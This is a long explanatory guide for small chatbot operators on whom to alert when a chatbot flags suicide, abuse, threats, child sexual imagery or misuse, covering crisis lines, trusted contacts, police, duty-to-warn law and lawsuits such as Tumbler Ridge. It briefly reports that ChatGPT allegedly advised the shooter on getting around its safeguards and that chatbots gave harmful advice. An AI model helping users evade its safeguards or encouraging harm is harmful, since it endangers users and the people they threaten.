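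Calls to the Lifeline rarely lead to an emergency dispatch. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reports dispatches in 2.0% of nearly two million calls, including cases where the person agreed to the visit. Drapeau works for Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers the Lifeline, and many of the centres reported their figures voluntarily. Dispatches were more common when a third party called about someone at imminent risk, at 39% and 48% of such calls in two datasets from 2020 and 2021. In both datasets, these dispatches happened more often without the at-risk person's agreement than with it. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%.

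Fear of the police or of being hospitalized may stop a student from calling. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) argues that hotlines lead people into harmful encounters with police and psychiatric wards. Samaritans NYC, by contrast, doesn't trace calls and won't send police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. That may reassure a frightened student, but it limits what the line can do for someone who is losing consciousness. An operator should check a line's policy before displaying its number.

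Samaritans, which operates in Britain and Ireland, can help even when the owner has only an email address for the student. Anyone worried about another person can ask Samaritans, anonymously if they wish, to phone, email or write to that person. Samaritans later confirms only whether it reached them. A business may have to use the separate form for professional referrals, which requires the person's consent. The simplest solution is for the chatbot to ask the student whether she would like Samaritans to contact her.

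There is fairly good evidence that crisis lines help people who call for themselves. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone lines, and all reported less suicidal distress after the calls. Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025) reports that 88% of interviewed callers credited the call with stopping them from killing themselves. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes a study that linked 988 to fewer suicides among young people, with larger reductions in the ten states where calls had risen most. This last result is a correlation, and those states may differ in other ways.

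There is much less research on calls about someone else. Gould and colleagues couldn't follow up the people at risk, so they don't know whether the calls helped. They cite a Quebec study of four programmes for the families and friends of suicidal men. The men's suicidal thoughts and attempts declined after all four. Those families and friends knew the men, unlike an owner calling about a student they have never met.

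### Trusted contacts and parents

A relative who receives a worrying message can check on the user in person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) announced a way for ChatGPT's adult users to arrange this in advance. The user names one other adult in the settings. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week for the feature to turn on. Either of them can end the arrangement later.

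If the user then writes about suicide in a way that OpenAI's automated monitoring flags as a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact. It encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people reviews what the user wrote, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

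OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives a sample message that names the user, says that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the recipient to listen and to ask plainly about suicide. A contact who can't reach the user should try another channel or another trusted person, and should call emergency services if the danger may be immediate.

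This design avoids some of the worst outcomes. The user has chosen who will find out and gets a chance to tell that person first. Human review should also remove many false alarms. The short message protects the user's privacy, but it doesn't tell the contact whether the user mentioned a plan for tonight or a passing thought.

The feature also helps only users who set it up beforehand and have someone suitable to name as a contact. It covers suicide and self-harm but not violence or abuse. The contact may be asleep when the message arrives, and OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service. Some users may stop confiding in the chatbot once they learn that it could alert someone. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how users react or whether the notifications help.

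Trusted Contact is available only on personal ChatGPT accounts, not in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI doesn't describe a version for apps built on its API, and the developer tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed earlier don't include a similar feature. So if a student has named her sister as her contact in ChatGPT, Trusted Contact won't alert her sister to what she writes to the study companion, even if the same words in ChatGPT would have led to an alert.

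The owner could build something similar, and collecting the contact's details is the easy part. *Challenges and recommendations for mental health providers during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that counselling services usually ask for an emergency contact before the first session, whereas hotlines have to ask someone already in crisis, who may not be able to tolerate the questions. Like the counselling services, the owner can ask early, on the sign-up form.

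Reviewing the alerts is harder. If alerts from the less accurate filter in the earlier example went to contacts automatically, they would alarm about 200 families a week. If the owner checked each one first, an alert about a 2 a.m. message would wait until morning. As a compromise, the chatbot could offer to write to the contact and do so only if the student agrees. This would prevent most false alarms but would not help a student who refuses.

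Teenagers can't use Trusted Contact, but their parents can link accounts through ChatGPT's parental controls and receive an alert when there are signs of acute distress. A parent is the obvious person to alert about a child in danger, unless the parent is the one putting the child at risk.

Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers and therapists, and showed them chatbots' replies to children in trouble. Some objected to replies that told the child to talk to a parent. One said that if a child is going hungry because of a parent's addiction, raising it with that parent could be "a really bad thing". Another warned that telling parents about a pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities. They didn't always agree. One thought that sending a child to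 speak to her mother could be very dangerous, while another endorsed the same suggestion. Cha and colleagues also note that a guardian who monitors a child's account could be the person harming the child.

The practitioners were assessing advice, which a child can ignore. A notification takes the decision away from the child, so it calls for more caution. The owner should not contact a parent about a message that mentions trouble at home. Contacting a parent may still be unsafe when the message mentions no such trouble, because children often understate abuse. Where the law allows it, a safer default is to let students under 18 choose which adult to notify, such as an aunt or a teacher.

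### Emergency services

If a student writes that she has already hurt herself or will do so within hours, the owner should call emergency services if there is any way to find her. Emergency services can make a welfare check, a visit to see whether a person is safe. In Britain, Samaritans will call an ambulance on a worried person's behalf.

The dispatcher first needs a location. 988 counsellors can't see exactly where a caller is, but in rare cases they ask a 911 dispatcher to trace the call, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* explains. Trans Lifeline describes one method, in which the phone company remotely switches on the location sensors in the caller's phone. But these techniques locate the phone that made the call, so if the owner calls about the student, the dispatcher gets the owner's location, not the student's.

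The owner has to supply any details that could help identify or locate the student, such as a full name, a phone number, a billing address or a school mentioned in the chat. The app's records may also include an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but this normally shows only an area, not a house. A 911 call goes to the centre for the caller's area, so the owner should begin by saying where they think the student is.

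Emergency workers don't always find the person, even with a location. They failed in about 14% of dispatches at the centres in Drapeau's largest dataset. In the two sets of third-party calls about imminent risk, the shares were 12% and 8%. Most third parties probably knew the person's address, so an operator could expect a higher failure rate.

The owner may never learn what happened. Gould and colleagues followed up 36 cases in which a counsellor had emergency workers sent to someone. The counsellors knew that the workers had found the person in 20 cases and had not found them in one, but heard nothing definite about the other 15. When contact fails, 988's policy suggests trying the person again, asking a friend or relative to check on them, giving the details to a mobile crisis team, or asking the police to keep checking. The owner can at least send the student another message.

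The police can themselves be a danger. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public records of 10,615 people whom American police shot and injured or killed between 2015 and 2020. Signs of mental illness or substance use were present in 2,454 of these cases, and 67% of those people died. Police were responding to a suicidal or behavioural crisis in 563 of the 2,454 cases, and to a request for a wellbeing check in 91. Most of the people shot had threatened or attacked others, but 245 had shown signs only of harming themselves. A clinician or other non-police responder was present in 21 cases.

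These records include only encounters that ended in a shooting, so they can't show how dangerous a typical visit is. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reports that American emergency centres received at least 24 million crisis-related calls in 2023. The crisis calls and wellbeing checks in Ward and colleagues' data led to about 109 shootings a year, or about one for every 220,000 calls. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different years, and the risk per police visit is higher because police went to only some of the calls. That risk still appears very small compared with the risk to someone who has just hurt herself.

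Police can also do serious harm short of a shooting. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) describes a two-year investigation that found thousands of incidents in which police used Tasers, batons and other non-lethal force on people in crisis. A visit from officers can frighten or humiliate a student even if nobody touches her. An owner who called the police about every flagged message would often harm students who had only written about Hamlet.

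Police will not always come either. The sheriff of Sacramento County, California, no longer sends deputies to mental-health calls where no crime is taking place, according to Police1's *Mental Health Outreach*. Since 2024, dispatchers have also had structured questions to help them decide whether to send responders or transfer the caller to 988. EMS1 cites a survey in which 40% of dispatchers felt they lacked adequate tools for callers at risk of suicide.

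The owner can help by reading out the student's exact words, saying when she wrote them, and saying what they don't know. They can also ask whether a mobile crisis team is available. If the owner guesses that the student might have a weapon, officers may arrive expecting one.

### A threatened person

If a boy writes that he will hurt Mr Harris on Friday, Mr Harris may know at once whether to take it seriously. He could stay at home, tell the head teacher or go to the police. But to warn him, the owner has to work out which Mr Harris the boy means, and a surname in a chat log may not be enough. Warning the wrong teacher would frighten him needlessly and leave the intended victim unprotected.

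Warning the right person can also go badly. Mr Harris might confront the boy, or tell colleagues about a threat that turns out to be a joke. If the threatened person lives with the user, as a partner or parent might, the user could see the warning first and become more dangerous.

Research offers little help with this choice, but some organizations have policies on it. When a caller describes a plan that could seriously injure someone else, Samaritans contacts emergency services if it has enough identifying information, with or without the caller's consent. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a New York University proposal for chatbot companies, in which staff would review threats and refer those that are credible, specific and imminent. Companies would decide how to handle worrying content that isn't clearly illegal, and 988 could support users who are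 themselves in crisis.

Both approaches rely on officials or crisis services instead of contacting the target directly, which makes sense for a small operator too. The police can look for earlier incidents and registered guns, and decide how to approach the boy. They can also warn Mr Harris, so that he doesn't have to rely on an email from a stranger. The owner should contact Mr Harris or his school directly if Friday is tomorrow and the police haven't responded, or if the law imposes a duty to warn.

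A threat with no target, time or place gives the police little to act on. The chatbot can ask what is going on and offer a crisis line, particularly if the user seems frightened by their own thoughts.

### Child-abuse hotlines

When a student writes that someone at home hits her, a child-protection agency can investigate the household and, if necessary, take steps to keep her safe there, which no crisis line can do. A child-abuse hotline can take the report or explain where to send it. It needs to know who the child is, where she lives, what happened and who may be responsible. An alert that contains only a username and a sentence about being hit probably won't give the agency enough to act on, so the chatbot should encourage the student to contact the hotline or a safe adult herself. If the violence is happening now, emergency services are the better choice because an investigation takes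 time.

The way the chatbot introduces the hotline matters. In one of Cha and colleagues' scenarios, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A practitioner thought that a child who didn't realise the relationship was abusive would never call a number labelled "national sexual assault". Another said that children tend to run from words such as "abuse", even when the word fits. School staff must report what a student tells them, but one practitioner expected that telling children this would terrify most of them. These are the opinions of a few experienced people, but an operator can follow them at no cost by describing in ordinary words what the service does.

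Reporting also has risks. The abuser may guess that the student spoke and punish her before the agency acts, and a mistaken report puts a family through an investigation. If someone at home might be reading the student's account, the owner shouldn't write to it about the report. The law requires some people and businesses to report regardless of these risks.

In the United States, reports of sexual images of children go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which can pass them to the police and, unlike a local child-abuse hotline, specialises in material from the internet. If the chat also suggests that an adult is threatening a child right now, the owner should call the police without waiting for NCMEC to process the report.

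### The model provider

The provider can do little for a student in danger, because it knows less about her than the owner does. Reporting her to the provider could hurt her if it treated her words as a violation and blocked her from the chatbot mid-conversation.

Misuse is a better reason to contact the provider. It may be able to see whether a stolen key is producing similar requests elsewhere, and its specialists can assess questions that the owner can't, such as one about a pathogen. To investigate, the provider needs the time of the requests, the request IDs and the safety identifier. The owner shouldn't wait for a reply before cancelling a stolen key, because the support queues described earlier can be slow or fail.

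If the chatbot has given a student dangerous advice, the owner should first give her a correction and then change the app's instructions. If the model keeps giving such advice, the owner should also tell the provider, since other operators use the same model. A short example with the personal details removed will be more useful than a general complaint.

### Choosing a first and second recipient

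The table gives a starting order for whom to notify about each kind of alert, with separate rows for suicide and abuse. E marks an entry supported by some research, and J marks one based on judgement, including official advice without data on results. The two E entries need caution because the research concerns people who called a crisis line for themselves or third parties who mostly knew the person at risk. For every kind of alert, emergency services come first if someone's life is in immediate danger and the owner has any clue to their location (J).

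| Alert | First recipient | Second recipient | Move to the second when |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in danger: suicide or self-harm | The user, whom the chatbot directs to a crisis line (E) | A crisis line, which the owner calls for advice (E) | The user states an intent or plan and declines help (J) |
| User in danger: abuse | The user, whom the chatbot helps to find a safe adult (J) | A child-abuse hotline, or adult services for an adult (J) | The owner can identify the person at risk (J) |
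| User may harm others | The police, if the threat includes a target and a time or place (J) | The threatened person or their school (J) | The police can't act in time or ask the owner to pass on a warning (J) |
| CSAM | NCMEC or its counterpart in another country (J) | The police (J) | A child may be in danger now (J) |
| Misuse of the model | The model provider (J) | The police (J) | The requests suggest a plan to hurt people or commit a serious crime (J) |
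| Harmful chatbot | The affected user, with a correction (J) | The model provider (J) | The behaviour returns after the owner changes the instructions (J) |

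## When knowledge of a threat creates a duty to warn

The law may not require the operator to call the police about the boy who threatens Mr Harris, even if calling is the right thing to do. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, where judges have developed much of the law case by case, the starting rule is that nobody has to rescue a stranger. A strong swimmer can watch a stranger drown without being legally liable to the family. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, applies the rule even to a person who realises that someone else needs help. In some other countries, including France and Germany, ignoring a person in peril can be a crime if helping would have been safe.

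The common-law rule has exceptions. People who create a danger must take reasonable care to prevent harm from it, and people who undertake to protect someone can be liable if they do it carelessly. A special relationship with the victim or with the person making the threat may also create a duty to act. The best-known American case about such a relationship concerns a therapist and a patient.

### Tarasoff and the identifiable victim

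In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, said during treatment that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that his doctors decided he needed to be confined and notified the campus police. The officers found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and Poddar killed her.

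Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued after a therapy patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that once therapists determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person, they must take reasonable care to protect that person, for instance by warning them or telling the police. A therapist who made a reasonable judgement about the danger that turned out to be wrong would not be liable.

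The parents also sued the campus police, who had known about the threat and briefly held Poddar. The court rejected that claim because the officers had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff. The officers had much the same information as the therapists, but only the therapists had a duty, because Poddar was their patient.

Four years later the same court limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had threatened no particular child. Under *Tarasoff* and *Thompson*, a threat against "Mr Harris" is more likely to create a duty to warn than a threat against "some teacher".

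Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognise no such duty. California put its duty into a statute in 1985, and therapists there can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt the duty in 1999. In 2016 Washington's highest court extended the duty to victims a therapist could have foreseen, even if the patient had never named them.

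Duty-to-warn rules apply mainly to mental-health professionals. If the owner of the study companion were a therapist who used the chatbot to treat patients, the rules could apply directly. A court would have to extend them to cover anyone else.

### The argument for including AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts should extend the duty to companies such as OpenAI and Google. She argues in the Lawfare article and in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026) that these companies have special knowledge of threats, can act on it, and owe their users less confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient. She proposes a narrow duty that would begin when an automated system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the conversation. It could initially cover only the most serious and credible threats.

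AI companies know things that others don't, because people tell chatbots about their violent thoughts and most companies have software that detects such conversations. But Lior accepts that predicting violence is hard even for clinicians, and a company's reviewers usually aren't clinicians. Therapists raised a similar objection in the 1970s, and the court answered that it would judge them by the standards of their profession. Reviewers of chatbot conversations don't belong to an established profession with such standards, so the objection is stronger against a duty for AI companies than it was against one for therapists.

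Many conversations also lack an identifiable victim. Some involve rage with no target, and in others only the user is in danger. In the lawsuit *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it before the son killed himself. Lior argues that so many flags could support a duty to protect the user, perhaps by alerting an emergency contact named in advance. That would go beyond *Tarasoff*. A California appeal court held in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) that *Tarasoff* didn't require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents.

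A company can easily respond to a threat by suspending the account or telling the police, but a false report can harm the user, and a large company would make many of them. A therapist sees dozens of patients, while the largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. If a company with 500 million users wrongly reported just one in 100,000 of them each week, the police would receive 5,000 false reports a week. Suspension also gives a company little control over a user, who can often open another account.

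The argument is weakest on confidentiality. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise to the patient, while AI companies operate under looser rules, at least in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy law. This removes one objection to a duty to warn but is not a reason to impose one, and it matters less in countries with stronger privacy law. Lior also recognises that a broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users more closely and give governments access to what they find.

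A duty based on knowledge could also discourage companies from monitoring, since a company that doesn't look for threats won't know about them. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness now that the potential for serious harm is clear. But her proposal makes the problem worse, because a company could avoid the duty by having no human reviewers. Courts could reduce the incentive not to monitor by asking what a company should have known, or legislators could require monitoring, as some of the statutes discussed in the next section do.

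### Tumbler Ridge

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia is the most direct test of this argument so far. OpenAI has said it banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. According to Lior, OpenAI discussed the case internally and decided not to notify the authorities, because the conversations didn't meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

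On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the banned account. His apology doesn't establish that the law required OpenAI to alert them.

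Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims began suing OpenAI in California in April 2026. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a blog post researched with the help of Anthropic's Claude, counts 38 cases in federal court in California: seven filed by families in April, thirty more filed on 2 September, and the province's. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the premier blamed OpenAI for the September cases, saying it had walked away from mediation.

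The plaintiffs' account of what happened inside OpenAI is still an allegation. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges staff flagged the conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused. The province bases its legal claim on Tarasoff and wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school.

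Seven other claims accompany it. One is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. Others concern ChatGPT itself and OpenAI's decisions about who could use it, including a claim that the company restored access to a user it had banned for violent misuse. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards. Such claims may be easier to bring than one for failure to warn, because a company that helped create a danger can't rely on the rule that strangers have no duty to rescue.

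OpenAI has so far mostly argued about where the trials should take place. In motions described by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Sharma found that, as of 22 September, OpenAI had not responded to the merits of any of the cases. If the cases move to Canada, California precedents such as Tarasoff won't bind the judges.

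OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's conversations secret. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share them with the government. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the conversations released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. They may show how specific the warning signs were, but the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had to act on them.

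### The Florida State University case

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, and the widow of one of them alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

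OpenAI would have a harder time arguing in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it knew nothing, because it had banned the shooter's first account. It could still argue that the conversations didn't reveal a specific plan, or that it had no special relationship with the shooter. The Florida court could therefore reject the widow's claim without deciding what a company must do after its staff have reviewed a threat.

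OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, the American constitutional protection for free speech. The widow replies that the amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor of the same attack filed a separate lawsuit in August 2026.

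Courts have let some other chatbot cases continue. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That case was mainly about the product's design. In April 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so the ruling was about procedure. Sharma wrote in September 2026 that no court had applied a Tarasoff-style duty to an AI company, and the December ruling on secrecy did not change that.

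### Does a homework app have a special relationship with its users?

If the Tumbler Ridge families win, the owner of the study companion, who has no staff to review flagged accounts, would not automatically have a duty to warn. Some small operators could still have one even if the families lose.

The California Supreme Court has described a special relationship as one in which one person depends on another, who has some control over their welfare. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), which arose after a student stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory, the court held that universities have this relationship with their students during activities such as classes, partly because students depend on the university for a safe environment, which it can control. The owner of the study companion controls only the chat, so they can close the boy's account but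 can't keep him away from Mr Harris.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) may be the most helpful precedent for an untrained operator. The parents of a young man who killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. Some of the pastors had visited him in hospital after an earlier attempt. Even so, the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional, and that knowing about the danger was not enough to create a special relationship. A court would therefore probably not impose such a duty on someone who has only read a student's messages.

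In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court also held that a social networking site had no duty to warn a user who died after buying drugs from someone he had met there. The court reasoned that the site's recommendations and notifications were neutral tools that had not created the risk. A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot is different because it writes the replies itself, sometimes to lonely young teenagers. That argument is stronger against a companion chatbot designed to win users' trust than against one that mostly explains algebra.

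Selling the study companion to a school could change the owner's duties. Schools already owe duties to their pupils, and an owner who agreed to watch for threats on a school's behalf might share responsibility for doing so properly.

### Promising to monitor

A small operator is more likely to acquire a duty by making a promise. California courts follow two sections of the Restatement that deal with this. Under section 323, a person who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary for someone else's protection must perform it with reasonable care. They can be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk or if the other person relied on the service.

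Section 324A extends this rule to cases where a third party is harmed. It applies when carelessness increases the danger to the third party, when the harm happens because somebody relied on the service, or when a person takes over a duty that someone else already owed to the third party, as the owner might do for a school.

Suppose the operator writes on the study companion's website, "Our safety team reviews every worrying message." A mother reads this and stops checking her daughter's account. If there is no safety team and her daughter comes to harm, the mother could argue that she relied on the promise. Her claim would be much weaker if the operator had written, "Software checks messages for signs of danger, but a person may not see them."

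Installing a filter without telling anyone is less likely to create a duty, because nobody can rely on a filter they don't know about. Courts also commonly ask whether a careless service left people in more danger than having no service would have, and a filter that misses a message usually leaves them in no more danger. An owner therefore has little reason to avoid filters because of this rule.

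The owner can also take on a duty by making a promise during an emergency. If the owner tells a student's sister that the police are on their way, she may decide not to go herself. The owner must then call the police, and tell her if the police refuse to go.

In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman said that a Yahoo employee had promised to remove fake profiles of her but the company then did nothing. A federal appeals court held that the statute protecting websites from many claims about users' posts barred her claim of negligent undertaking, but not a claim based on the promise itself. Courts haven't settled how far that statute protects the operator of a chatbot that writes its own replies, so a small operator shouldn't rely on it.

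British Columbia will have a similar problem in its claim about OpenAI's public commitments. It may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on those commitments, an element Sharma lists as untested. A parent who chose a homework app because of its safety page could probably show reliance more easily.

### Reasonable care without expertise

If the owner has a duty, a court will ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. It won't expect an ordinary person to assess a patient as a psychiatrist would, but inexperience doesn't excuse failing to do what any sensible adult would do. People who claim a special skill may have to meet the standard that goes with it, so an owner who advertises the study companion as an "AI counsellor" risks being held to a counsellor's standard. A plaintiff could also cite the provider's advice to developers as evidence of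 what was reasonable. OpenAI, for example, recommends that a human monitor reports from users.

American judges sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it could prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but it is useful for comparing the chatbot owner's options.

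At two minutes each, the 227 weekly alerts in the earlier example would take about seven and a half hours to read, and the more accurate filter's 47 alerts would take about an hour and a half. If the owner has promised human review, a court could well think this a small burden compared with the possible loss of a life. Calling the police about all 227 would be a much greater burden, mostly on students who were in no danger. Reasonable care is therefore more likely to mean reading the alerts and calling the police about the few that contain a name, a time or a plan.

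### One alert read, another left unopened

Suppose the boy writes on Tuesday that he will hurt Mr Harris on Friday. The owner opens the alert on Wednesday, decides the boy is joking and does nothing. On Friday the boy attacks Mr Harris, who sues the owner.

Mr Harris would first have to show that the owner had a duty. Reading the alert probably doesn't create one, for the same reason the campus police had none in Tarasoff. If the owner had promised the boy's school that a person would review threats, Mr Harris would have a better case, because the school may have relied on that promise in deciding not to monitor the app itself. The court would then ask whether the owner's decision was reasonable. The message named a target and a day, and a call to the police would have taken minutes, so "I thought he was joking" would be a weak defence. If the owner had asked the police for advice and followed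 it, the owner would have a much stronger defence, even if the boy had still attacked.

Suppose the alert sat unopened in the owner's inbox until Saturday. Without a promise or a special relationship, the owner probably had no duty to open it. But if the owner had promised to review alerts, leaving it unopened could be harder to defend than reading it and misjudging it, because even a careful person can misread a message. The owner couldn't use not knowing about the threat as a defense, because they had promised to check.

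In either version, Mr Harris would also have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. If the owner had only a username and didn't know which school the boy attended, the police might not have found the boy or Mr Harris in time. OpenAI could similarly argue that a warning might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, because the police already knew of the shooter's mental-health crises.

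The table separates settled legal rules from predictions about how courts would apply them to small operators. It describes American common law, and a statute may impose a duty where the common law doesn't.

| Situation | Owner read the alert and did nothing | Owner never opened the alert | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise and no special relationship | Probably no duty to warn | Probably no duty to warn | The rule that strangers need not rescue is settled. Applying it to chatbot operators is a prediction. |
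| The owner promised human review and someone relied on it | Probably a duty, and liability if the decision was careless | Probably a duty, and little defence for the missing review | The rule on undertakings is settled. Applying it here is a prediction. |
| The owner is a therapist and the user is a patient | A duty to warn or protect in 29 states, if the threat meets the state's test | Possibly the same duty, if a competent therapist would have opened it | The duty is settled for therapists in those states. Applying it to unread chatbot alerts is a prediction. |
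| The chatbot encouraged the attack | A possible claim about the product, made stronger by the owner's knowledge | A possible claim about the product | Courts have let some such claims proceed, but the outcome for a small operator is a prediction. |

Ignoring alerts therefore gives a small operator less legal protection than it may seem to. Reading the alerts probably won't create a duty to warn where none exists. If the chatbot is encouraging students to hurt themselves or others, the operator may be liable whether or not they read the conversations, and reading them gives the operator a chance to correct the chatbot.

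## Reporting and response duties set by statute

A legislature can impose a duty on the owner of the study companion even where the courts would not. Most of the new chatbot statutes, however, require less than a duty to warn. They make the operator show a crisis line to a user who mentions suicide, but rarely require it to tell anyone else. American law on sexual images of children does require a report to an outside body.

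The owner needs to know whether each law covers small operators, what triggers it, whom they must tell and what the penalty is. A state's law can apply even if the owner lives outside that state. California's chatbot laws cover people who offer companion chatbots to users in the state, so they could apply to an owner in Ohio with students in Fresno.

### California's crisis protocol

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator has a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The operator must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and publish details of the protocol on its website.

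The operator doesn't have to tell a parent, the police or anyone else about a particular user. From 1 July 2027 it must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals and describes its protocols, without any personal information. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The crisis protocol covers only suicide and self-harm, so the boy's message about Mr Harris wouldn't trigger it.

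SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. A shop's returns bot is therefore outside the law. The owner of the study companion might argue that explaining a textbook is analysis of source information, but the word "only" weakens that argument if the chatbot also comforts students. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), interprets the law's definition as covering any chatbot that can recall a user's past interactions and meet their social needs when prompted, even if nobody designed it for companionship. The owner would have a stronger case for exclusion if the study companion forgot each conversation and steered students back to their coursework.

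An operator with a single chatbot may also fall outside SB 243. The law defines an operator as someone who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available, and a platform as one that lets a user engage with "companion chatbots". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, concludes from this wording that SB 243 applies only to platforms offering several chatbots. On that reading, the law would not cover the study companion, which is a single chatbot.

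The owner shouldn't rely on this, because a committee's analysis of a later bill doesn't bind a court, and California's codes commonly treat the plural as including the singular. Eichen and Leong describe SB 243 as covering anyone who makes a companion chatbot available, and don't mention the distinction. A crisis referral is also easy to build and worth having anyway, so the owner would gain little by leaving it out.

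### The PAUSE bill and its human moderator

California legislators also considered requiring a person to read the alerts. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, in February 2026. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a suicide-prevention organization, sponsored the bill. It defined an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in California, so someone offering a single chatbot would have qualified.

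The trigger was a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Because the definition included harm to others, the bill, unlike SB 243, would have covered the boy who threatened Mr Harris. Keyword detection alone would not have been enough to identify such an expression.

After the first such statement, the chatbot would have had to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support, display 988's contact details, and warn that a second statement within 72 hours would pause the conversation. During the pause, the chatbot would have shown a similar message but generated no further replies until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. The moderator would have had to choose a course of action under the operator's published policy and record the reasons. That policy could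 allow the moderator to resume the chat, suspend the account, or notify "appropriate contacts or authorities", but the bill didn't specify when to choose each option.

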